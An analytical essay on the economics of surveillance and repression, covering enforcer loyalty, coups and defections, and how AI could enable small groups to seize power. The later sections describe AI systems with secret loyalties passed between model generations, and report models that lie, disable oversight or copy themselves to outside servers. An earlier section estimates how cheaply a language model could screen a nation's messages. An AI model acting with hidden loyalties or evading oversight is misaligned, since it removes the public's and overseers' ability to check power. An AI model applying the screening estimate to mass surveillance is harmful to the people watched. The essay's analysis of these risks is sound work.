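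Digital surveillance may do less harm of this kind, because people don't have to wonder which friend is reporting on them. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) tested this in a survey experiment with over 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds made students less willing to take part in civic life, but digital surveillance was less likely to reduce their trust in other people or their view of the government's legitimacy. If this is true outside the experiment, a ruler who replaces informers with software can frighten people just as well while doing less damage to the economy and his own reputation.

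### The price of following someone

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated what it cost American federal agents to track a suspect day and night for 28 days.

| Method | Agents on duty | Cost over 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following covertly by car | 5 | $184,800 | $275 |
| Following covertly on foot | 5 | $168,000 | $250 |
| Radio beeper and one car | 2 | $70,760 | $105 |
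| GPS device on the suspect's car | 0 | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone company's location service (cheapest) | 0 | $30 | $0.04 |

An FBI agent cost about $131,000 a year in pay and benefits and worked 2,600 hours, or about $50 an hour. Following someone unnoticed takes about five agents, so that one of them can follow whichever way the person turns. Their five cars add $25 an hour. With a GPS device, two agents spend an hour fitting it and another hour removing it, which costs $200, plus a $40 monthly fee.

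The beeper sends out a radio signal that lets agents stay out of sight, but two of them still have to drive after it. It costs a little less than half as much as car pursuit. GPS cuts the cost of car pursuit by a factor of 770 because it reduces the agents' time from 3,360 hours to four. These figures exclude equipment and the time spent studying the data. Unlike an agent, a GPS device can't show who is in the car or whom the driver met.

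Bankston and Soltani wrote their essay in response to a 2012 Supreme Court case in which police had tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito observed that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Police rarely followed anyone for a month because it cost too much. Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts treat a new technique as a violation of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper, which would cover GPS but not the beeper. The court never adopted this rule, but in 2018 it decided that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past movements from his phone company. Some agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers instead.

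### The price of reading everyone's messages

Reading people's messages used to take even more labor than following them, but a language model can now do the first reading. In August 2025 OpenAI charged 5 cents per million tokens of input and 40 cents per million tokens of output for GPT-5 nano, the cheapest model in its GPT-5 series. (A token is a word or part of a word, and three English words make about four tokens.)

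Suppose a country has 16.4 million residents, as East Germany did in 1989, and each sends 100 messages a day, averaging 20 words. Each person then writes 2,000 words a day, or about 2,700 tokens. Instructions telling a language model what to look for add 300 tokens, and its answer takes 100. The table compares the model with a person who reads 250 words a minute and earns $10 an hour.

| | Language model | Human reader |
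|---|---|---|
| Cost per resident per day | $0.00019 | $1.33 |
| Cost per resident per year | $0.07 | $487 |
| Cost for the whole country per year | $1.1 million | $8.0 billion |

The human readers would number about 273,000, each working eight hours a day without a day off, which is nearly as many as the Stasi's staff and informers combined. A model that cost ten times as much as GPT-5 nano would still cost 70 cents per resident per year.

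The estimate covers only the cost of reading the messages. A government would also have to obtain the messages, which encryption can prevent, and store them. OpenAI restricts the use of its models for surveillance, so the government might have to run its own model. The listed price is therefore only a rough guide to what it would pay.

### Arrests instead of benefits

Cheaper information can change how a government deals with discontent. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) starts from the problem that people who fear punishment hide what they think. A dictator who can't tell determined opponents from mildly unhappy people can still spend money on schools, welfare and other benefits for everyone. This won't win over the determined opponents, but they will struggle to organize a large protest if the mildly unhappy don't join them. If he can identify the determined opponents, arresting them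 may be cheaper.

In an invented county of 100,000 people, 100 are determined opponents of the government. Benefits that keep everyone else content cost 20 per resident, or 2 million in total, and each arrest costs 2,000. If only one arrest in 20 catches a real opponent, the police need 2,000 arrests to catch them all, at a cost of 4 million, so the government will choose benefits. If surveillance raises the success rate to one in two, the police need only 200 arrests, at a cost of 400,000. The government will then choose arrests, half of them mistaken, and everyone else will lose their benefits.

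Xu tested this using China's Golden Shield Project, which the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. The project began with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring, and the ministry later added street cameras. Counties completed their systems at different times, so Xu could compare them. Once a county had the system, it spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, while spending less on welfare and providing fewer other public goods.

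The ministry may have started with counties where it expected trouble, which would make the system seem to cause arrests. Xu compared counties with similar histories to allow for this and found much the same results. Some of the extra security spending may have paid for equipment, but that wouldn't explain the extra arrests. The results are good evidence of a scale effect. In Becker's model better detection can reduce punishment, but these governments seem to have used better detection to arrest people they would otherwise have had to appease.

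Governments also buy surveillance in response to unrest. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found that Chinese local governments bought more face-recognition technology after protests in their area. To test whether it worked, they used the weather, which affects how many people protest. Good protest weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. This suggests that the purchases helped governments prevent protests, though it doesn't separate the effect of the software from that of the police who used it.

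Phones and social media help protesters as well as governments. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2023) include both effects in a model of governments that try to stop opponents before they can act. They conclude that new technology may still strengthen authoritarian control and make a wide range of human rights abuses easier.

### The people behind China's cameras

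In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance still depends mainly on people. Police officers, neighborhood committees and employers watch people the government distrusts, with the help of technology. Pei estimates that informants make up roughly 1 percent of the population, about the same share as in East Germany, although many seldom report anything. If he is right, digital surveillance has so far added to human surveillance more than it has replaced it.

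One reason is that somebody has to act on the information. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) describes Han Zhang's argument that data from cameras and social media can't stop a protest unless local police and "grid workers", each responsible for a few streets, respond to it. Governments have found it hard to check whether these local agents were patrolling and reporting. Zhang calls his framework a "two-layer panopticon". Like Bentham's hidden inspector, the agents may prefer not to look, so a government gains from watching them as well as the public.

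### Repression that outsiders don't see

Cheaper surveillance could lead to more repression without human rights groups reporting more of it, because governments can hide what they do. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) models a government facing activists who may organize. If they do, the government can give in or repress them, and it can pay to keep the repression secret. Secrecy helps the government because open repression reveals that an organized opposition exists, which may encourage others to join it.

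When secret repression becomes cheaper, the government hides some repression it would otherwise have carried out openly, and represses some activists whose demands it would otherwise have granted. Total repression can therefore rise while visible repression falls. For example, if a government goes from 100 open and 20 secret arrests to 60 open and 90 secret, outsiders see arrests fall by 40 percent although the total has risen by 25 percent.

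Titova and her coauthors found this kind of negative relationship between open and hidden repression in records from Brazil's military dictatorship. They also estimated that in Russia, visible repression rose between 2020 and 2025 while total repression stayed close to its maximum. The Russian estimate relies on opinion surveys, so it could be wrong if people were afraid to answer honestly.

Their model covers the cost of secrecy, not surveillance, but surveillance may lower the cost of secrecy. Police who know in advance who will lead a march can detain that person at home on an unrelated charge, with far fewer witnesses than at the march. People who are too afraid to organize won't appear in any count of arrests, open or secret.

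### Democracies use these tools too

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in countries with very different governments.

| System | Where | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Read license plates |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects in public places |
| Slimme Check | Amsterdam | Flagged possible welfare fraud |
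| Lavender | Israel | Identifies suspected militants |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Flags people as security threats |
| Sfera | Moscow metro | Recognizes passengers' faces |

*Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) describes a study of six AI systems. The researchers found features that can help authoritarian rule in democracies as well as dictatorships, such as combining many databases and relying too heavily on automated decisions. Private companies, alone or with governments, first developed four of the six systems. Police in Moscow used Sfera to identify people from earlier protests and arrest them before new ones. Israeli soldiers could act on Lavender's recommendations with little human review.

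But the systems were not equally harmful. Bernard notes that preventive repression was mainly a problem in China and Russia, while in the United States and Israel the concern was more often safeguards that existed on paper but did little in practice. Safeguards can also work, as when Amsterdam tested its fraud system for bias and dropped it after a pilot still produced unfair results. Six systems with such different purposes can't show how common any of these problems are, especially since Sania and her coauthors had to choose systems with enough public information.

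### False alarms and silence

Checking the results can be expensive even if reading the messages costs almost nothing. Suppose 1,000 of the 16.4 million residents in the earlier example send messages about organizing a protest on a given day. The model flags 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The police now have a list of 900 organizers and about 164,000 other people. If each case takes an hour to check, they need over 20,000 staff a day. At $10 an hour, checking costs more than 500 times as much as reading the messages.

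A government can shorten the list by flagging only the clearest cases, but then it misses more organizers. A government that doesn't mind hurting innocent people could save money by skipping the checks and punishing everyone on the list, but this would weaken deterrence, as wrongful fines do.

Surveillance also changes what people write. The Bundesarchiv reader points out that a state that punishes disagreement can't easily learn what its citizens think, because they become careful about what they say. This is why the Stasi wanted informers in pubs and at family parties. If half the organizers in the example stop using their phones to plan protests, the model finds only 450 of them, but the number of false alarms hardly changes. Cameras and location data are harder to evade, because people still have to go somewhere to meet, but this kind of data reveals less about what anyone intends to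 do.

Accurate information is of little use to a government that can't or won't act on it. In the 1980s the Stasi had more staff than ever, but fear of bad publicity kept it from treating opponents as harshly as before, and it couldn't reduce the growing number of people who wanted to leave. Its officers were heavily armed in 1989, but they didn't resist when citizens began occupying Stasi offices that December, starting in Erfurt.

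## Why those who command must keep their enforcers loyal

Enforcers can refuse orders, take bribes, desert or seize power themselves. A count of guards would still have included the Stasi officers who gave up their offices in December 1989, but the government could no longer rely on them. Coups are a serious risk for dictators. According to McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, they caused more than two thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

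### The loyalty premium

The loyalty premium is what a ruler must pay an enforcer above the going wage to keep him obeying orders. Suppose guards earn the going wage of 100 a month for ordinary duties but need 60 more to obey an order to shoot at a crowd. A force of 1,000 then costs 160,000 a month instead of 100,000. If the ruler could satisfy the crowd with concessions costing 130,000 a month, he would use force when guards obeyed for the going wage but make concessions when he had to pay the premium.

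The size of the premium depends on how secure the ruler looks. Let d be the amount of money that would make up for a guard's dislike of shooting people, p the chance that the ruler falls anyway, and L what the guard would lose if a new government put him on trial for it. He obeys if the premium is at least

d + pL.

If d is 20, L is 400 and p is 10 percent, the premium is 60. If p rises to 50 percent, the premium becomes 220 and each guard costs 320. Loyalty is therefore most expensive when the ruler is weakest. He can lower the premium by threatening to punish guards who refuse, but the threat is less effective if they expect him to fall.

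Taking a bribe is much like shirking in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model. If a guard's employment rent is 600 and he has a 10 percent chance of losing his job for taking a bribe, he will accept any bribe above 60. To make him turn down a bribe of 100, the ruler must raise the rent to 1,000 or catch corrupt guards more often.

### Paying the army or keeping it weak

A ruler also has to persuade soldiers that he will keep paying them after the danger has passed. *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes* (Besley and Robinson 2010) models a government that needs an effective army but fears a coup. According to the summary in *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn* (Amegashie 2014), a ruler who can credibly promise high future pay buys the army's loyalty, while a ruler who cannot make that promise keeps the army small.

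*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) applies the same problem to new democracies. Soldiers expect an elected government to cut the army when it gets the chance, so they may seize power first. In a related model of civil wars by Acemoglu and his coauthors (2009), some governments keep their armies too weak to defeat rebels, while others build armies larger than the war requires, as a commitment not to cut them later.

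McMahon and Slantchev doubt that governments have such trouble making credible promises to their armies. A government cannot disband its army overnight, so the continuing threat of a coup should give it a reason to keep paying. This argument is more convincing for gradual cuts than for cases where a ruler can dismiss the leading officers in a single night.

### When soldiers can bargain

Police and secret police handle most everyday repression, but they have too few people to stop a crowd of tens of thousands. Svolik argues in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (2012) that a dictator facing such a crowd needs the army, and that the resources soldiers use against the crowd also let them threaten him.

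Tunisia's presidents avoided this by keeping the army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. They accepted the risk that an uprising would overwhelm the police, as one did in the winter of 2010–11. A ruler who faces a very large threat can't take that risk and has to give the army whatever it demands. In Cuba in 1936, President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill that expanded the army's role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach him, and Congress complied because it expected a coup if it refused.

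Between these extremes, soldiers hint at a coup to get more money or influence, and the ruler defies them to see whether they mean it. Sometimes one side misjudges the other. In *Contracting on Violence* (2013), Svolik therefore predicts that the army is most likely to intervene when the threat from the public is moderate, and he reports that data on military interventions support this.

### Does a stronger army make a coup more likely?

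McMahon and Slantchev argue that a ruler can strengthen the army against an enemy without accepting a higher risk of a coup. A general who takes over also inherits the ruler's enemies, so he has less to gain from a coup when those enemies are strong.

In their model, let s be the army's strength, measured against the ruler's own guard, and T the enemy's strength. A coup succeeds with probability s/(s + 1), and the army defeats the enemy with probability s/(s + T). Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth b, and attempting a coup costs him c. He stays loyal if

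b × s/(s + T) ≥ s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − c.

The table uses the values behind the paper's graphs, b = 0.25 and c = 0.30, for an army with a strength of 4.

| Enemy's strength | Chance of defeating the enemy | Value of staying loyal | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.10 |

The general stays loyal only in the last row. If the ruler knows that the enemy's strength is 1, he can prevent a coup by cutting the army's strength to about 2.2, but this lowers the army's chance of winning from 80 to 69 percent. A ruler who knows the enemy's strength therefore never faces a coup in this model.

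Coups happen when the general knows how strong the enemy is and the ruler has to guess. A ruler who builds an army of strength 4 because he expects an enemy of strength 4 will face a coup if the enemy's strength turns out to be only 1. If he instead keeps the army at 2.2 and the enemy's strength is 4, the army has a 35 percent chance of winning.

Svolik also attributes coups to missing information, but in his account the soldiers lack it. They can't always tell whether the ruler has kept his side of the bargain. McMahon and Slantchev reply that an army can easily see its own budget. They also cite research that found fewer coups during wars and international crises. That finding fits their model, but soldiers at the front may also have fewer opportunities to plot.

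Their result depends on the assumption that the enemy remains after a coup, which is reasonable for a foreign army. They also apply the result to domestic threats, but a crowd that only wants the ruler gone may go home when he leaves. Their general also cannot simply refuse to fight, an option that Amegashie's model allows. Amegashie finds that a ruler may pay soldiers enough to prevent a coup but not enough to make them fight a revolt. His example is Egypt in 2011, where the army probably would not have overthrown Hosni Mubarak on its own but wouldn't use force to save him.

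### Secret police who look after themselves

Dragu and Przeworski (2018), in *Preventive Repression*, model security agencies that try to prevent opponents from organizing. The agents in these agencies can enrich themselves by using their political influence to take some of what the ruler gains from power, or through corruption, which doesn't directly reduce the ruler's gains.

Dragu and Przeworski find that a ruler and his agents are both better off, and the ruler is more likely to stay in power, if politics is the agents' only way to enrich themselves. Corruption distorts their incentive to prevent threats to him. For example, an officer who makes his living from smugglers may spend his time on them instead of on the opposition. Letting enforcers steal is therefore a poor substitute for paying the loyalty premium, even though other people pay for the corruption.

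Svolik is more worried about enforcers' political influence because the soldiers he describes can use it to threaten a coup. A ruler may find secret police easier to tolerate if they can't defeat the army.

### Leipzig, Manila and Beijing

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig past thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen. Some militiamen had refused to turn up. Helmut Hackenberg, the local party official in charge, asked Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time and told his forces to hold back. Nobody ordered them to fire, so we don't know whether they would have obeyed. BTI Blog's *Militaries Hold the Key to Power in a Dictator’s Endgame* classifies East Germany as a case in which the army stayed in its barracks. The departure of East Germans through Hungary had already weakened the government, and the Soviet Union, which had sent tanks in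 1953, showed no sign of doing so again.

The effect of refusal was clearer in Manila. Ferdinand Marcos had claimed victory in the disputed presidential election of February 1986 and still controlled most of the army. On 22 February, after Marcos discovered a coup plot by officers close to his defense minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, Enrile and a senior general, Fidel Ramos, turned against him. They had only a few hundred soldiers, but huge crowds surrounded their camps to protect them. Two days later, helicopter crews sent to attack the rebels landed and joined them, and a marine colonel delayed obeying an order to shell their camp. Marcos fled the next day. The first defectors may have been saving themselves, but each new defection made it riskier for the remaining troops to shoot, as the formula for the premium implies.

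In 1989, Xu Qinxian, the commander of China's 38th Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing, but his refusal didn't stop the army. Video of his court-martial appeared online in November 2025. *長平：中共若攻台會出現「抗命士兵」而沒有「抗命將軍」* (盧, 2026) reports that he gave two reasons: history would condemn soldiers who killed innocent people, and state institutions should have discussed such an order first. According to Head Topics' *Impact of the Release of the Trial Video of Xu Qinxian*, he also told the court that he hadn't wanted to take part himself. The authorities imprisoned him, and his army went in under other officers. On the night of 3 June, troops from several armies shot their way into the city, killing at least several hundred people.

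Xu's objections were strong enough to outweigh the risk of prison, so d varied widely between officers. But the leadership could replace him quickly, and most commanders had little reason to think the leadership would fall. In Manila, the men who refused could join an alternative government.

East Germany's border guards could disobey more easily, by fleeing, because they worked within sight of the West. About 2,500 fled between 1961 and 1989, roughly 90 a year from a force of about 50,000. The government tried to keep out recruits with close relatives in the West and gave guards bonuses and leave for stopping escapes. It also sent guards out in pairs and kept changing the pairs, so that neither man could be sure the other wouldn't shoot him if he ran. This probably prevented many desertions, but it took two guards to watch a stretch of fence where one might have been enough.

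### Older ways to secure loyalty

Rulers have often used foreigners as guards because foreigners have less sympathy for the local population. In 2011, Bahrain's monarchy survived an uprising with the help of 1,200 Saudi troops, according to Svolik. But a ruler who borrows troops depends on the government that lends them. In 1989, for example, East Germany's leaders could no longer count on the Soviet army.

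Rulers can also maintain rival forces so that no single commander can seize power. But the rivals can stop each other from protecting the ruler. During Ukraine's Orange Revolution in 2004, Amegashie notes, intelligence officials warned that if Interior Ministry troops came to Kyiv to use force, the army and security services would defend civilians.

Privileges are a form of loyalty premium. Roman emperors gave their guards cash, and Svolik suggests that the businesses run by the Egyptian and Syrian armies served the same purpose. Rulers also recruit from groups that already do well under them. Saddam Hussein filled Iraq's security services with men from his home area, Tikrit. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, such officers have a higher b. If b were 0.45 instead of 0.25, the general facing an enemy of strength 1 would stay loyal.

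Some rulers may also choose less able officers. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue that a competent subordinate is more dangerous because he can better judge when betrayal would benefit him. McMahon and Slantchev reply that it is cheaper to hire the best general and give him fewer resources. China's leader, Xi Jinping, seems to have done the reverse. Antena 3's *Cum și-a pierdut liderul Chinei încrederea în proprii generali*, which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that Xi trusted his generals less as the armed forces grew stronger. In early 2026 he removed Zhang Youxia, a general with combat experience who had helped rebuild the armed forces. Hundreds of the remaining senior officers then spent ten weeks studying Xi's speeches and the confessions of corrupt officials, according to Tibetan Review's *China’s top military brass undergo 10-week Xi Jinping orientation*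 (2026). But the army did have corruption, so disloyalty may not have been Xi's only concern.

Shared guilt can lower the premium a ruler pays for loyalty. A guard who has already killed for the ruler may face trial whatever he does next, so obeying again adds little to his risk. The opposition can raise the premium by promising to pardon enforcers who change sides.

Enforcers may stay loyal because they fear what would happen to their whole group if the government fell. Svolik expected officers from Syria's Alawite minority, to which the ruling Assad family belonged, to fight hard for this reason. The army did fight for more than a decade, but it collapsed within two weeks in late 2024. Four days before he fled, Bashar al-Assad had raised career soldiers' pay by half.

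### Did refusal decide the outcome?

Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, studied forty cases between 1946 and 2014 in which mostly nonviolent protests threatened a dictator. They argue that the army ultimately decides whether he survives, and they find that the type of regime and the army's record of human rights abuses largely explain whether it shoots or defects. However, they included only protests that had already faced substantial repression, because they assumed that the police have to fail before the army becomes decisive. Their sample therefore can't show how often a dictator survives because his police stay loyal and the army never has to choose.

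It is also hard to tell how far soldiers' refusal causes a government's collapse and how far it results from it. Soldiers are more likely to refuse when they expect the ruler to fall, and their refusal makes his fall more likely. In Leipzig much of the collapse came first, while in Manila the defections did more to bring down the government.

The Arab uprisings of 2011 offer a better comparison, because several rulers faced mass protests within a few months of each other. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia fell within a month of the first protests, and Mubarak in 18 days. Svolik attributes both outcomes to the armies' refusal to put down the uprisings, although later accounts dispute whether Ben Ali ever ordered his army to shoot. Enough Libyan troops stayed loyal for Muammar Qaddafi to hold the capital for six months despite NATO bombing, and Assad lasted almost 14 years. The countries differed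 in other ways, but it is hard to explain such large gaps without the soldiers' choices. Those choices partly reflected how each regime had treated its army. Ben Ali's army had few privileges to lose, while Assad's father had spent decades tying his officers' fate to his own.

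## Automated enforcement and the concentration of power

Ben Ali and Mubarak lost power after their armies declined to put down the uprisings against them. If machines could have done the soldiers' work, the soldiers' refusal might not have mattered. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a country and keep control of it. The part of their argument that concerns enforcement has three premises and a conclusion:

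1. Rulers have needed many people to use force for them, and those people could refuse.
2. AI systems and robots could do these people's work.
3. Someone could make such systems obey only a few people.
4. A small group could therefore hold power that earlier rulers could not.

Leipzig and Manila support the first premise, although in Beijing the leadership replaced the general who refused. The other premises are about the future, so the evidence for them is less direct.

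### Cheap force and force that nobody can refuse

Tokson's *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025) gives three reasons why automated policing could help authoritarian rulers: it costs less than paying officers, it leaves a commander with fewer people to win over, and it can be used to carry out orders that people would hesitate to obey. Replacing officers with machines also removes people who might tell journalists about abuses.

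His example of hesitation is South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff and politicians barricaded the doors and pushed back the soldiers, who didn't fire. When one soldier pointed his rifle at an opposition spokeswoman, she asked whether he wasn't ashamed, and he backed down.

Lower cost and the absence of anyone who can refuse have different effects. In the earlier example, a ruler could satisfy a crowd with concessions costing 130,000 a month, and guards earned 100 plus a loyalty premium of 60 if he looked safe or 220 if he looked likely to fall. The table compares those 1,000 guards with two smaller forces that could also control the crowd. (The figures are invented.)

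| Force | People who must obey | Monthly cost, ruler looks safe | Monthly cost, ruler looks weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 guards | 1,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
| 500 guards and 20,000 of equipment | 500 | 100,000 | 180,000 |
| 20 operators and 120,000 of machines | 20 | 123,200 | 126,400 |

While the ruler looks safe, the guards with equipment are the cheapest way to use force. When he looks weak, concessions cost less than either group of guards, but the machines cost even less. He can therefore keep using force when he would otherwise have had to give in.

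The 20 operators would have much more bargaining power than any 20 guards, because each is harder to do without. If they each demanded more than 500 a month, five times the going wage, concessions would again be cheaper than coercion. A ruler would avoid this problem only if he could run the machines himself or replace the operators easily.

### What machines can do without people

Davidson and his coauthors write about AI that surpasses top human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and about robots that can fully replace soldiers. In 2025 they thought it plausible that such systems would exist within five or ten years.

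The police systems in use are much more limited. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, reports that China has about 700 million surveillance cameras, or one for every two people. Software can search hundreds of thousands of them for, say, someone in a green hoodie and advise the police where to send patrols. In March 2025 Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Lenovo chose the cities of Yichang and Wuyishan to try the system first, and people there still set the goals and approve the most important decisions.

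Police who use robots still need officers to make arrests. Police in Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot called Bin Xiaoxin in 2025, but in October of that year Weber wrote that Chinese robots could only identify suspicious behavior, not arrest anyone. Tokson describes patrol robots that recognize a wanted person and follow him until the police arrive, and others that knock suspects over or fire a net at them. Police also send officers to check on dissidents in person.

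Software can already punish people without touching them, for example by blocking their train tickets. No officer has to carry out the order, so enforcement is fully automated. But it works only on people who need the service and can't get it elsewhere. China's ration coupons similarly worked only until villagers could buy food in markets.

According to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*, the American military used Anthropic's model Claude mostly to sort intelligence, and also for operational planning and cyber operations. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that Claude was reportedly involved in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and helped with targeting in the war with Iran. These uses reduce the need for analysts and staff officers more than the need for soldiers.

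But a plotter wouldn't have to automate a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the fight. Cost may also soon stop being an obstacle. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. The estimate doesn't cover when robots will be good enough to do a soldier's job.

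### Whom would the machines obey?

Davidson and his coauthors describe two kinds of loyalty that would be dangerous in an AI system. The first is singular loyalty, which is open. A president might insist that military robots follow his orders because he is commander-in-chief, and the designers might not settle what the robots should do when an order is illegal. The second is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could replace his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then have them build successors secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass this loyalty on to the next, and eventually an army would buy a system that had it.

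A third danger, exclusive access, makes both kinds of loyalty easier to create. If only a few people can use the most capable AI, they can have it plant loyalties that nobody else has the skill to find.

Researchers have trained models to hide their intentions, but in 2025 the deception was still basic and easy to detect. Developers also have trouble making models reliably obey anyone. Weber notes that some language models already lie, disable their oversight mechanisms or get onto outside servers. At a May 2026 hearing about the military's use of Claude, one judge called the model "still unpredictable" and another called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

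Unreliable robots would protect the public from a ruler less well than soldiers with a conscience do. Soldiers protect the public because their refusal depends on the order, and they are far more likely to refuse to shoot at a crowd than to refuse to guard a bridge. If 5 percent of a ruler's 1,000 robots failed at random, he would still have 950 to send against the crowd. If each robot also had a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of attacking someone without orders, such an attack would happen about once every ten days.

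Copies of the same model may also all fail or refuse at once. Suppose a ruler needs at least half of his 1,000 enforcers to obey, and each has a 40 percent chance of obeying. If they are people who decide independently, about 400 will obey and he will almost certainly fail. If they are copies that all respond the same way, there is a 40 percent chance that they all obey. If each enforcer's chance of obeying is instead 60 percent, enough people will almost certainly obey, but there is a 40 percent chance that none of the copies will. Real soldiers influence each other, so they fall somewhere in between. Even so, automation would help a ruler most with orders that most people would refuse.

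The unreliability of automated enforcement offers some protection if the ruler knows about it, because he may keep human guards in case the machines fail. If he doesn't know, it only adds danger. Davidson and his coauthors point out that a leader could stage a coup with systems that only seem loyal, and then lose power to them. The protection is also unlikely to last, since developers are trying to make their systems more reliable for good reasons unrelated to coups.

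### Developers as the new people who can refuse

An automated army would still depend on the people who build, supply and repair it. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 is the best test so far of whether a developer can refuse a government.

Anthropic's contract terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in February that it could not "in good conscience accede", according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). The Pentagon's spokesman said the same day that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed mainly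 about who should set the limits.

The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the military and its contractors from using Claude. A few days earlier he had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply it. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism of the government, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label made under a different law. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

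On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

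The dispute shows that a developer can refuse, but it has to foresee the order and build in the refusal beforehand, whereas a soldier can decide when he sees the crowd. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's built-in restrictions stopped Claude more than once from doing tasks that government users asked for. But Lin found that the company had no backdoor access to models running in national security systems, so it couldn't have stepped in once a model was there. Developers may not even learn how a government uses their systems, since contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

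If one supplier refuses, a government can also turn to another. BGR reports that executives at rival companies pushed to replace Claude, while some of their employees campaigned against the government's label. Suppose each supplier independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing to help with an unlawful project. The government's chance of getting help is 20 percent with one supplier, but rises to 67 percent if there are five and it needs only one.

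Switching suppliers takes time, though, which gives a developer some power in the short run. The Pentagon banned its contractors from using Claude but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A ruler in the middle of a coup might not have six months to switch, but he could keep using the copies of the model he already had.

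Employees could make switching harder by refusing together. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and Forethought suggests that AI researchers organize around shared limits, because their high salaries show how much their employers need them. But companies also hope to automate AI research, and engineers would then lose this power, as soldiers would, because their employers would no longer need them.

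Some refusals may also be temporary. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current AI isn't reliable enough, and said such weapons might one day be critical for national defense. His objection to domestic surveillance was about democracy and didn't depend on how well the technology works.

Relying on developers has a drawback even if they refuse wisely, because a company that could stop an army from acting would itself be very powerful. Its executives are among the people Davidson and his coauthors worry about most. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court but doesn't want companies to decide how much surveillance people face. It calls on Congress to set the limits by law in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, an article carried by Homeland Security News Wire.

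### Ruling people who are hard to predict

Weber accepts that AI will let China's government use fewer police officers, but he doesn't think this will make the government secure. It will still rule 1.4 billion people who can surprise it, and its leaders will still make mistakes.

One of his examples is the protests against Covid lockdowns in November 2022. The largest were in Shanghai, where people were angry about ten deaths in an apartment fire more than 3,000 kilometers away. Another is a student craze in 2024 for cycling 65 kilometers from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng at night to eat dumplings. The authorities had plenty of cameras and drones but misjudged how popular the rides would become. They watched the rides for weeks, then abruptly banned them when tens of thousands of cyclists blocked the highway.

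These cases are good evidence that surveillance doesn't stop crowds from forming, but weaker evidence that a crowd could defeat an automated police force. The authorities did stop the cyclists. The government dropped most of its covid restrictions within weeks of the protests, but we can't tell whether it would have done so with enough robots to clear the streets. Surprise helps protesters most when the government needs time to gather forces it can trust, and robots could shorten that time.

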